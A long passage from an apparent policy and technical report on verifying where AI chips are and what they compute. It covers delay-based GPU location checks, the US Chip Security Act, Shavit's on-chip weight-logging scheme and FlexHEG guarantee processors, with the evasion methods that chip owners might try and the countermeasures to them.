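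The smaller circles are less secure because they assume that the chip's connection is no faster than usual. An owner with "dark fibre", an unused cable leased for private traffic, avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. A chip in Shenzhen on such a line might answer in 27 milliseconds when ordinary traffic over the same distance takes 40, and the curve would place it too close to Singapore. It still could not answer in less than 17 milliseconds, the physical limit for that distance. A verifier worried about a well-funded adversary should therefore rely on the physical limit, and needs landmarks close enough that chips in permitted locations can answer well within that time.

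### What the method assumes

The most important assumption is that the signing key stays inside the chip. With a copy of the key, a laptop beside the landmark could answer almost instantly for a GPU in Shenzhen. Attackers with physical access can extract such keys from Intel processors, though nobody is known to have done so with an NVIDIA GPU. Each GPU has its own key, so a smuggler with 1,000 GPUs would need to extract 1,000 keys.

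Signing also has to be fast, because every millisecond the chip takes to sign adds 150 km to the circle's radius. A TPM takes at least 300 milliseconds to produce a signed report, which would add at least 45,000 km, more than the circumference of the Earth. Subtracting the usual signing time from the measured delay is risky, since an owner who found a way to sign faster would make the chip seem closer than it is.

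The implementation plan avoids the problem by separating identification from timing. The chip proves its identity once, when it opens an encrypted connection to the landmark, and the landmark then times short messages over that connection. The connection's key now needs the same protection as the signing key. This is difficult for GPUs, which generally need the server's CPU to run such a protocol. The plan says that the CPU should only relay messages signed by the GPU. If the CPU could answer alone, the landmark would be measuring the distance to whatever computer held the key. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the driver on the CPU holds the session keys, so location checks would need a different arrangement.

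The landmarks' positions must also be known and secure. A landmark that someone had secretly moved, or whose software reported false times, could make a smuggled chip seem close. The plan proposes renting servers from established cloud companies, running the timing software in attested enclaves, and using a calculation that still works if a fraction of the landmarks are compromised.

### Recognising a GPU by its hardware

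In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by characteristics of its hardware instead of by a key, which someone could extract. Chips of the same model differ slightly because manufacturing is not perfectly uniform, so a verifier could record a GPU's fingerprint before export and compare it with later measurements. An attacker would have to imitate the physical behaviour of a particular chip, which is harder than copying a key.

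In small-scale tests, their prototype recognised previously measured GPUs with up to 100% accuracy. A national system would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips, and even at 99.9% accuracy it would misidentify 100 in every 100,000. It would also have to allow for chips aging and running at different temperatures.

A fingerprint identifies a chip but doesn't show where it is. If taking the fingerprint took a second, a signal could cross the world several times before the result was due, so the owner could measure the GPU in Shenzhen and send the result through Singapore. To help verify location, the fingerprint has to be tied to a fast reply from the same chip. For now, it is more promising as a second check on a chip's identity than as a replacement for its key.

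### How accurate the measurements are

IAPS estimates that delay-based methods are precise to within 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and the network. The implementation plan cites a 2022 study by Kohls and Diaz that achieved a median error under 100 km in Europe, using 80 landmarks from a network of 3,500 computers. Sheng and colleagues achieved similar precision in the United States in 2024 with 450 landmarks.

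An error of 100 km hardly matters when checking whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but it matters more near a border. The Taiwan Strait is only about 130 km wide at its narrowest, and half the errors exceed the 100 km median. For such places, the plan recommends extra landmarks or antennas that receive authenticated signals from Europe's Galileo satellites, which are harder to fake than ordinary GPS signals.

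These figures come from research on computer networks, not from GPUs. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that the method has been demonstrated on H100s, but showing that GPUs can respond does not establish how accurately a network of landmarks would locate them. The results also come from Europe and the United States, while many smuggling routes pass through Southeast Asia. Where the infrastructure is less developed, an internet provider may send domestic traffic through another country, so a chip at its declared location can appear much farther away than it is. According to the plan, researchers still need to test accuracy in the countries where chips are allowed.

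Poor connections inside China are less of a problem because the verifier only has to confirm that a chip is in a permitted country, not find it once it has left.

### Chips that do not answer

A chip that is switched off or disconnected from the internet cannot respond to a location check. A chip that does not respond may be in a warehouse, broken, awaiting resale or running in Shenzhen. It may also be where it should be, behind a firewall that blocks incoming messages, as most firewalls do by default. Some legitimate data centres are deliberately cut off from the internet for security.

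IAPS considers a chip's failure to respond a useful clue, especially if the chip used to respond. The clue is more useful if a register records who bought each chip and where it should be, and if owners have to report when they sell a chip or take it out of service. An inspector can then ask about a specific unresponsive chip. To avoid accusing honest owners, the implementation plan would flag a chip only after suspicious readings had persisted for hours or days.

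Machines could also keep checking whether their neighbours are still present, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes. These checks show that the machines are together but not where they are, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid notice. The method could help with an offline data centre if inspectors visited periodically to collect the records.

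### Who the smugglers are

In the usual scheme, a company buys servers as a legitimate customer and sends them on to China. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that US prosecutors indicted three Chinese nationals in November 2025 for allegedly moving chips through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips. C4ADS (2026) found that restricted NVIDIA chips were still reaching China, some through universities and others through intermediaries in Southeast Asia.

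These smugglers are physical attackers because they possess the servers, but their methods in these cases are commercial: front companies, false destinations and resale. A location check would force them to tamper with each chip, keep it offline or accept a higher chance of being caught. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) said in Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that trackers could be an effective deterrent for this reason.

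Deterrence is weaker if profits are large. Marketplace cites a Financial Times report that at least $1 billion worth of banned NVIDIA chips was circulating on China's black market in 2025. A government that wanted the chips could also pay for dark fibre or a laboratory. IAPS concludes that location checks combined with a register would probably make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state attackers.

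### What the Chip Security Act requires

The bill covers only AI chips that are designed or marketed for data centres and exported from the United States, along with computers that contain them. The US Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably check whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to another country the department names.

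Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, sets out the version of June 2026, which he offered as an addition to the House's annual defence bill. It permits four kinds of mechanism:

- Periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be.
- Periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company or another organisation the department considers reliable. A US company would have to keep secure control of the chips throughout, including during repair and disposal.
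- Delay checks through a trusted landmark, using secure software or firmware.
- Other methods, or combinations of methods, that can show with significant confidence that a chip has not been diverted.

The "attestations" in the bill are a company's own statements, not reports signed by a chip. The department can also set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could therefore comply with the law by requiring only audits and no signal timing.

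| Time after the bill becomes law | What the Commerce Department must or may do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Must report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to require |
| 270 days | Must publish proposed rules |
| 1 year | Must issue final rules and start requiring a mechanism |
| 2 years, then annually for three years | Must report on possible improvements |
| Up to 2 years after an assessment of improvements | May require the improvements |

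These deadlines are longer than those in the original bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the 2025 version required mechanisms within 180 days, and that improved mechanisms might now be up to four years away. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner who knows the date can bring the chips back for the day.

The duty to report problems has become weaker too. Under the version that a House committee approved in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, the final rules had to require companies to tell the department whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, including when they found evidence of tampering. In the June text, the rules "may" include that requirement. Without it, the officials who could act on a failed location check might never learn of it. The department may, but need not, keep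 a register of each chip's location and user. Rehman argues that the register should be compulsory because it would help verify a future treaty.

The June text provides that nothing in it directs the department to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's function, such as kill switches or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a set area. Nor does it direct the department to require physical changes to the hardware for location checks. These clauses limit what the bill orders but do not prohibit such features. IAPS has suggested that chips could slow down or stop if their location cannot be verified, a form of licensing that goes well beyond this bill.

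The June text does not mention workload verification. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July, lists it among the methods to study, apparently in a passage marked for deletion. The department could still study it under a general provision on preventing unauthorised use. As the bill stands, a GPU in Malaysia would pass every location check while training a model for a Chinese company over the internet. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the department issued a separate rule on such remote use that month.

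The department can waive the requirements if they burden US competitiveness too heavily, they are inconsistent with national security, and its other export powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and explain the decision with figures.

### The bill's path into the defence package

Members of the House introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Senate's version included it by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

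The White House had opposed the measure in August, according to Semafor. Political support grew in November amid scrutiny of NVIDIA's ties to Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore being investigated for possibly diverting chips to China. Maggie Eastland reported in Business Standard that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December to include the bill in the final defence package. Her sources said that the bill had changed little and that negotiators expected to release the package within days.

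As of 5 December 2026, the bill was likely to pass but was not yet law. If it takes effect that month and keeps the June timetable, exporters will need a mechanism by December 2027.

### Cost and feasibility

IAPS estimates that a software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In a 2026 study, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET found delay checks more cost-effective than physical inspections. They concluded that the best system would probably combine delay checks with a small number of inspections.

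Delay checks can run often and on every connected chip, and inspectors can cover the gaps by visiting offline sites and investigating chips that don't reply. But BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes owners who pass audits by displaying non-functional replica servers after sending the real ones elsewhere. An inspector could expose the replicas by asking each GPU to sign a nonce, which a replica could not do. The owner might relay the request to the missing chip, but timing the reply on site would reveal the relay.

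The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, mostly for 10 additional employees. It expects the direct mandate on private companies to cost less than $214 million a year. That figure excludes what may be the largest expense, licensed exporters' spending on the mechanisms themselves, because conditions attached to an export licence do not count as a mandate under US budget law.

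The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In an interview reported in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that they could track the chips. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Less than three weeks later, the company announced that it would require many foreign cloud companies to verify their chips' locations.

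That makes "infeasible" hard to defend, at least for cooperative customers, and "untested" is a fairer description. Engineers have used signal delay to locate computers for more than two decades, but no published test covers a large fleet of GPUs whose owners are trying to falsify the chips' location. Industry groups had earlier asked for a full review of feasibility and standards before Congress legislated, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The June text partly meets this request by requiring an assessment before the rules, though only 60 days separate the report to Congress from the deadline for proposed rules.

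### New vulnerabilities and the backdoor dispute

Critics also fear that location checks would give attackers a new way into data centres. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the checks would be a software update extending the attestation features already in modern GPUs, and would add no hardware vulnerabilities. It also says that companies would run the checks themselves and notify the government only after confirming that a chip has been diverted.

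The reply is right about hardware, but new software can also have flaws, as the software on management controllers has. A location program should be safer if it opens connections only to listed landmarks, signs nonces and accepts no other commands. Letting companies run the checks protects customers' privacy, but the government then has to rely on a seller to report its own customers.

In July 2025, China's cybersecurity regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator based its case partly on American proposals to add tracking to exported chips. NVIDIA rejected the allegations.

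Transformer points out that a delay check needs neither a kill switch nor a hidden way to control the chip. But it adds that tracking and backdoors raise the same commercial problem for NVIDIA, because foreign customers who distrust American chips may buy others. Industry executives quoted in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* say that tracking rules would discourage export deals and send business to Chinese competitors. Supporters expect the rules to help exports to some countries. IAPS argues that reliable location checks could reduce the need for broad export bans, and under the June text, the department is to recommend where it could relax controls for chips that have them.

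The two sides could settle part of the dispute by publishing the code for the location check, so that customers could confirm it only answers landmarks. Customers would still have to trust the rest of the GPU's firmware.

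## Logging training runs on the chip: Shavit's proposal

A location check can show that a GPU is in Malaysia but not what it is computing there. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed the first detailed scheme for proving what AI chips have done while keeping the model secret. Each chip occasionally records a hash of the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in its memory. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and check that the transcripts account for the hashes.

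The scheme could enforce a limit on computation, a ban on certain training data or a cap on a model's score on a dangerous skill. Shavit assumes that the owner will break a rule only if it can still appear to comply. Refusing an inspection would count as a sign of guilt, as it does in a financial audit.

### The record on the chip

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers divide its weights into shards and put one on each chip. Every training step changes the weights, so a shard reflects all the training that came before it. The chip's firmware records the shard as follows:

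1. At a random moment, it pauses the chip's work. If the owner could predict the moment, it could swap in weights from a permitted model.
2. It hashes the shard.
3. It stores the hash in memory that only the firmware can write. Alternatively, it signs the hash and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust, and the chip resumes work only when the server confirms receipt.
4. It copies the shard itself to the owner's own storage.

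The hash stops the owner from later presenting a different shard as the one the chip held, without revealing the weights. The owner can edit the unsigned usage data that Fleet Intelligence collects, but could not edit this record.

Shavit's calculations assume an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days. More frequent snapshots would slow training more, because the chips in a training run wait for each other and pausing one can hold up all of them.

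### Checking the transcript

An inspector can't tell from a hash alone how the weights were produced, so the owner has to explain the hash with a training transcript. The transcript contains the code and settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved during training.

Repeating every run to check its transcript would take as much computation as all the original training. Shavit instead adapts *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), a method for proving who trained a model, in which the checker repeats only selected parts of the run:

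1. The owner gives the inspector hashes of everything in the transcript.
2. The inspector chooses some segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next.
3. The owner loads the data and checkpoints for those segments into a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster confirms that they match the hashes.
4. The cluster repeats the training in each segment and compares the result with the owner's checkpoint or with the shard that the chip recorded.
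5. It checks whether the run obeyed the rules and outputs only a pass or a fail.

The comparison in step 4 cannot use hashes, because repeating a training run gives slightly different numbers. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 up to 101. GPUs split long sums into thousands of parts, and different GPU models combine the parts in different orders. The small differences add up over many training steps.

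The cluster therefore accepts a result W′ if it is close enough to the owner's weights W:

‖W − W′‖ < ε

Here ‖W − W′‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights and ε is the largest distance allowed. If ε is too small, honest owners fail the check, but if it is too large, a dishonest owner can alter the run and still pass.

Shavit adds two rules to make transcripts harder to fake. Every run has to start from random weights that the inspector can regenerate from a short seed. Otherwise the owner could present one long, forbidden run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. The chip could also log a hash of the settings and data before training begins. The owner would then have to commit to the data before any snapshot exists, and so could not invent data to fit one.

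### Tracking chips from the factory

Inspectors can draw a fair sample only if they know which chips exist. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so Shavit proposes counting the chips there. A group of governments would then track the chips through cutting and packaging to the buyer. If any went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible.

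A registry like the one suggested for location checks would then record each chip's owner. An inspector would compare the chip's serial number with the registry, read the log and look for signs of tampering. The serial number would also show whether the owner had secretly sold the chip.

The registry would be incomplete from the start. Shavit acknowledges that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find them all. Chip smuggling has since made the problem worse.

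### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a fraction f of a large chip population carries evidence of a violation. One random inspection misses it with probability 1 − f, and s inspections all miss it with probability (1 − f)ˢ. The chance of finding it is therefore

p = 1 − (1 − f)ˢ

| Share of listed chips with evidence | Inspections needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
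| None, because the chips are not in the inventory | No number is enough |

With f at 1%, 299 inspections are enough whether the owner has 100,000 chips or a million.

Some chips in a forbidden run will not have logged it. If a chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that it records at least one in 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. If the run used 1% of the chips for 30 days, f would be 0.95% and the inspector would need 314 inspections.

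Changing the number of chips does little to help the owner avoid detection. Using more chips for less time produces the same number of snapshots, spread over more chips. Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, because inspectors get more rounds in which to find one. Several companies could each contribute a few chips to one run, so an international inspector would have to sample all their chips as a single population.

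If a rule limits the computation used in a training run, a snapshot taken before the run crossed the limit does not prove a violation, because the owner might have stopped there. Shavit's figures therefore apply to runs of at least twice the limit.

Shavit estimated how many chip inspections it would take to detect a training run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world, with 90% probability, within 30 days of its end. If there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, it would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors would be enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Detecting smaller runs would take far more inspections because they use fewer chips.

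This arithmetic fails if some chips are missing from the inventory. Suppose an owner lists 100,000 chips and trains a forbidden model on 1,000 others. Inspecting every listed chip would reveal nothing. If 100 of the 1,000 were listed, f would be 0.1%, and inspecting 299 chips would reveal the violation only 26% of the time.

### Old firmware, stolen keys and hidden weights

The manufacturer would have to sign only firmware that keeps the log, but earlier versions without logging already have valid signatures. An owner could install an old version, train a forbidden model and restore the new version before the inspectors arrived, so the chip has to refuse old versions. Shavit adds that chips may have to attest, well before an inspection, that they have installed the update.

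An attestation still shows only what was running when it was made. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests either requesting attestations at random times or adding a hardware counter that advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware. Neither would help if the manufacturer colluded with the owner and signed firmware with a hidden way to stop logging.

The scheme also needs keys that the owner cannot extract, because an owner with a chip's key could send the inspectors' server a false log. Shavit doubts that chips can resist a determined owner with unlimited physical access, and relies on inspectors to find the damage that most hardware attacks leave. Inspection is less reassuring since the TEE.fail attack, in which researchers extracted a key without opening the processor. For accelerators that cannot attest to their own firmware, Shavit suggests permanently attaching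 a CPU to do the logging. The log would then depend on that CPU's security.

Finding the weights may be harder than protecting the log. Different programs store weights in different parts of memory, and firmware cannot easily tell them from other data. Shavit suggests that the owner declare where the weights are and that the chip also log the compiled program, so that inspectors can check the declaration later. A stricter version would let the chip run only programs that a trusted server had checked and signed.

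An owner might keep a permitted model in the declared place and a forbidden one elsewhere, perhaps disguised. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this as an open research problem. A separate processor that counts operations, as in the FlexHEG proposal, would not need to find the weights.

Companies also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit knew of no simple way for a chip to recognise training and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt. The guarantee would then cover only chips that the owner allows inspectors to monitor.

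An external sensor could fill part of this gap. In Kimpson's test of current readings from an H200, the monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden within declared inference, usually within about three seconds. Some episodes lasted only five seconds, so a chip that logs every ten days would almost certainly have missed them. But the sensor shows only that the chip did something undeclared, while a snapshot can identify the model. The sensor can also raise false alarms if its reference recordings are incomplete. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

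### Making repeated training match

Engineers can remove the rounding differences by fixing the order of every calculation. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 H100s. Anyone can repeat one of its training steps on a single NVIDIA GPU, Apple computer or ordinary processor and get exactly the same bits.

Their software, RepOps, which *Verde* (2025) also describes, makes every machine add numbers in the same order, round them the same way, and treat numbers very close to zero alike. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, and the order of the training data does not depend on the number of GPUs.

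With training like this, an inspector could set ε to zero and compare hashes directly. The trusted cluster would not need the same chips as the owner, whereas Shavit expected to need a separate trusted cluster for each chip type. The main drawback is speed. Donaghy and colleagues report that training took about five times as long as with optimised software.

Getting the same result every time on one type of chip takes less extra computing time. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites work on inference in which fixing the order of additions slowed matrix multiplication by about 20%. It also reports that the developers of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model, made their whole training system deterministic. An inspector could use this approach if their trusted cluster had the same chips as the owner's.

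*Hawkeye* (2026) leaves the owner's software unchanged. It reproduces an NVIDIA GPU's matrix multiplications bit for bit on an ordinary processor, provided the inspector knows which GPU model did the original computation. The results matched in every test, with matrices up to 4,096 by 4,096. Repeating a whole training step would also require adding the results from different GPUs in the original order.

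### Catching false transcripts

Rerunning a segment of the transcript exactly can show that it produces the stated result, but the owner may have invented the segment. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes one such attack, in which the attacker trains for a few steps, then constructs data that make a single step jump to the desired weights.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed fixing the starting weights and the order of the data in advance, which rules out this trick. They also found that a model briefly performs better on data it has just seen. An inspector can therefore test whether each checkpoint shows this effect on the data that the owner says came just before it. The test takes little enough compute to run on every segment, but Choi and colleagues do not claim it is provably secure.

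A developer can also cheat through the training code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of code that overwrites the weights with values hidden in the training data. Rerunning that code would produce the declared result, so inspectors would have to check that the code really trains the model.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients, the changes that training calculates for each weight, instead of the weights themselves. The method measures how much gradients differ when honest users repeat the same training on different GPUs, then rejects anything outside that range. It stopped every attack in their tests, while the original proof-of-learning method and Choi and colleagues' method each failed in at least one setting. But Su and colleagues designed it for customers who pay someone else to adapt a model, whereas an inspector would face an owner who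 chooses the training procedure. They also exclude attacks on the optimizer's stored data.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record a compact fingerprint of the weights at every step and repeat randomly chosen steps during training. An obfuscated program on the trainer's own computer signs the record, and they assume that the trainer cannot alter or copy it. That assumption is doubtful if the owner has time and money, and a signing key inside the GPU would be harder to misuse. Cryptographic proofs could replace the trusted program, but Liu and Sharma consider them usually too slow. One earlier system took almost a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters.

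| Method | What the checker compares | Extra cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | How well each checkpoint remembers recent data | As little as 1.3% of the training computation | Two language models |
| Su and colleagues | Gradients, allowing for rounding | 14.3% more computation | Language, vision and diffusion models |
| Liu and Sharma | Fingerprints of the weights, with some steps repeated | Up to 19% more time | Models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters |
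| Donaghy and colleagues | Exact bits | About five times the cost of optimised training | A model with 1.6 billion parameters |

Methods that repeat random segments of a training run can miss small falsifications. If the owner falsified 1% of a run's segments, repeating 299 would expose it with 95% probability. If the owner falsified one segment in 10,000, the probability would be only 3%. Random checks are adequate for enforcing a limit on total computation, because a large violation must exceed the limit by many steps, but not for finding a backdoor that the owner added with a few pieces of data.

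Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that there may be no way to know whether a transcript is the only one that fits the logged weights. They estimate that on-chip weight logging would take one to five years to develop, and a trusted data centre one to six years. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, still ranks cryptographic proof of training among the least mature options.

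### Reinforcement learning and inference

Shavit designed the scheme to check compliance with rules on large training runs. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari notes that the EU relies on developers' own figures and has no independent technical way to check them. Shavit's scheme could provide one. However, the amount of computation used in training has become a poorer guide to what a model can do.

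A developer can improve a model's answers by having the model use more computation for each response. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below the training limit could then match one above it, although many techniques stopped helping beyond a certain point. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view that training limits still help decide which models to examine but cannot be the only form of control.

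Reinforcement learning also makes transcripts harder to check. In many such runs, the model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The owner cannot commit to the training data in advance because the model writes it during the run. Repeating the run is harder too, because a tiny rounding difference can change one word and then the rest of the answer. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites tests in which changing the GPUs or the number of requests processed together changed the length of a model's answers by thousands of tokens (words or parts of words).

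The owner could save the answers in the transcript so that inspectors could repeat only the updates. Inspectors would still need to check that the model wrote those answers, for example by regenerating a sample on the same type of chip with deterministic software.

Reinforcement learning is also easier to spread across sites. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning needs fewer updates between devices than other training. A run could therefore look like many small jobs, and inspectors would have to link them through the weights they share.

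Weight logging adapts to inference better than the rules do, because a chip also holds a model's weights in memory during inference. Shavit suggests that inspectors could verify snapshots of those weights in a similar way to training snapshots. If 3% of random snapshots contained parts of one model, inspectors could estimate that the model occupied about 3% of the monitored chips' time. A rule could then limit a model's total use of computing power, including inference. However, the log would not record what users asked the model to do. It also would not cover copies running on consumer GPUs, which Shavit excludes to avoid monitoring personal computers.

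## A monitoring processor sealed in with the accelerator: FlexHEG

Shavit's scheme relies on the AI chip's own firmware to find the weights in memory and log them. The Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG, instead uses a separate monitoring processor, sealed in the same enclosure as the AI chip. This "guarantee processor" watches the data and instructions entering and leaving the chip and signs statements about the chip's work, for example that a training run stayed below a limit. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the signing keys and can disable the chip.

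The idea came from David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) developed it into a design in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, and ARIA commissioned three longer reports that followed in 2025. Petrie and colleagues were thinking mainly of rival states, which might accept limits on AI if they could check each other's compliance. The sealed processor would do the checking, because there is no inspector whom all of these states would trust with their AI secrets.

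### What goes inside the enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) places the guarantee processor between the AI chip and everything else. The sealed enclosure also contains the chip's memory, keeping it out of reach of the memory-bus attacks that broke Intel's and AMD's TEEs. The processor can encrypt and sign whatever leaves the chip. It can also report a conclusion without revealing the details, for instance that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train.

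The design would be public so that anyone could check it for hidden functions. The processor would send nothing out without the owner's knowledge and could work in a data centre with no internet connection. The tamper response would use circuits separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

One version of the device would only let its owner prove claims to others. A stricter version would also block work that breaks the rules. Proving claims only requires that tampering leave traces an inspector will find, since those traces would expose a violator who wants to stay hidden. Enforcement also has to work against a state that breaks an agreement openly and doesn't care about traces, so the enclosure has to disable the chip before the state can remove the rules.

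### Four ways to add it to an accelerator

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare four approaches. The quicker ones give weaker guarantees.

| Approach | Whose help it needs | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in a TEE on the server's CPU | The server's operator | Shortest | The owner can run other software instead |
| New firmware for existing parts | The manufacturer of the part, which has to sign the firmware | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Limited protection against physical attack |
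| Extra or replacement hardware | The companies that manage the servers | 2–4 years if integration is easy | The owner may detach it or feed it false data |
| Circuits built into the accelerator | The accelerator's designer | 3.7–7.9 years | Slow, and harder for outsiders to audit |

The last estimate combines the one to four years it might take to add the circuits to all leading designs with the 2.7 to 3.9 years that older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI work. If manufacturers began today, the change would be complete between 2030 and 2034.

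New firmware could use processors that GPUs already contain. NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small ones on each GPU, and one of them, the GPU System Processor, has full access to the GPU's memory. But a physical attacker can sometimes defeat secure boot by disturbing the chip's voltage just as it checks the firmware's signature, so that the chip accepts firmware it should reject.

A plug-in card could read the GPU's memory by direct memory access, much as Copilot read a PC's. The data would pass through several other components on the way, and a skilled owner might falsify it there. NVIDIA's confidential mode also currently blocks such reads.

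Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the guarantee processor on the path that data must take to reach the accelerator. They call a device in this position an interlock. It can stop data as well as read it, and it depends little on the accelerator's internal design. The network card is the best candidate for a quick version, because data-centre companies can already replace it with another manufacturer's model.

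However, the GPUs in an NVL72 rack exchange data with each other over NVLink, and only traffic to the rest of the data centre goes through the network cards. An interlock on the network cards could monitor what enters and leaves the rack, but it would have to read the GPUs' memory to determine what they do together.

An interlock closer to the chip has to handle more data. Petrie and Aarne assume that encrypting one byte takes about 75 operations and compare the total with the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations an H100 can perform each second.

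| Connection on an H100 | Data per second | Encryption work, as a share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe, towards the network | 128 gigabytes | 0.5% |
| NVLink, to other GPUs | 900 gigabytes | 3% |
| The GPU's own memory | 3,000 gigabytes | 11% |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates of the work involved. The 10–13% loss in Asad and Grunseid's training tests suggests that the slowdown could be greater. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that owners would tolerate an extra cost of 1–2% normally, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% if senior leaders strongly supported the system.

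### Counting operations across a cluster

Suppose a rule caps the number of operations that may go into one model. No single chip does all the work, and the owner could describe one large run as several unrelated small ones. Petrie and Aarne therefore have each interlock count every operation, on any chip, that could have influenced the data it holds:

1. The owner switches each accelerator off and on again to clear its memory.
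2. Each interlock gives itself a new random identifier and sets its own count to zero.
3. As its accelerator works, the interlock raises that count.
4. When it sends data to another chip, it puts its whole log in front. The log lists every chip that has contributed so far, with that chip's count.
5. The receiving interlock adds any chips missing from its own log. If a chip appears in both logs, it keeps the higher count.

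Since a chip's count only goes up, the higher of two figures is the later one. If interlock i receives data from interlock j, then for every chip s

Lᵢ[s] becomes max(Lᵢ[s], Lⱼ[s])

and the total for the data that i holds is the sum of the entries in Lᵢ.

For example, chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. B performs 1,000 more and sends its result back to A, which performs another 500.

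| Event | A's log | B's log | Total on the chip that acted last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computes | A 2,000 | B 0 | 2,000 |
| B receives A's result | A 2,000 | A 2,000, B 0 | 2,000 |
| B computes | A 2,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A receives B's result | A 2,000, B 1,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A computes again | A 2,500, B 1,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,500 |

If each chip kept only a single running total, chip A would add chip B's 3,000 to its own 2,000, counting its first 2,000 operations twice. Its final total would be 5,500 instead of 3,500, so a cap of 4,000 would stop a run that was within the limit.

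When the finished model leaves the cluster, an interlock signs a certificate containing the log, which is only about 30 megabytes for a million chips. If the owner later combines two models, the certificates show which chips contributed to both, so the count stays correct. The interlocks would enforce the cap by halting the run when the total reached it.

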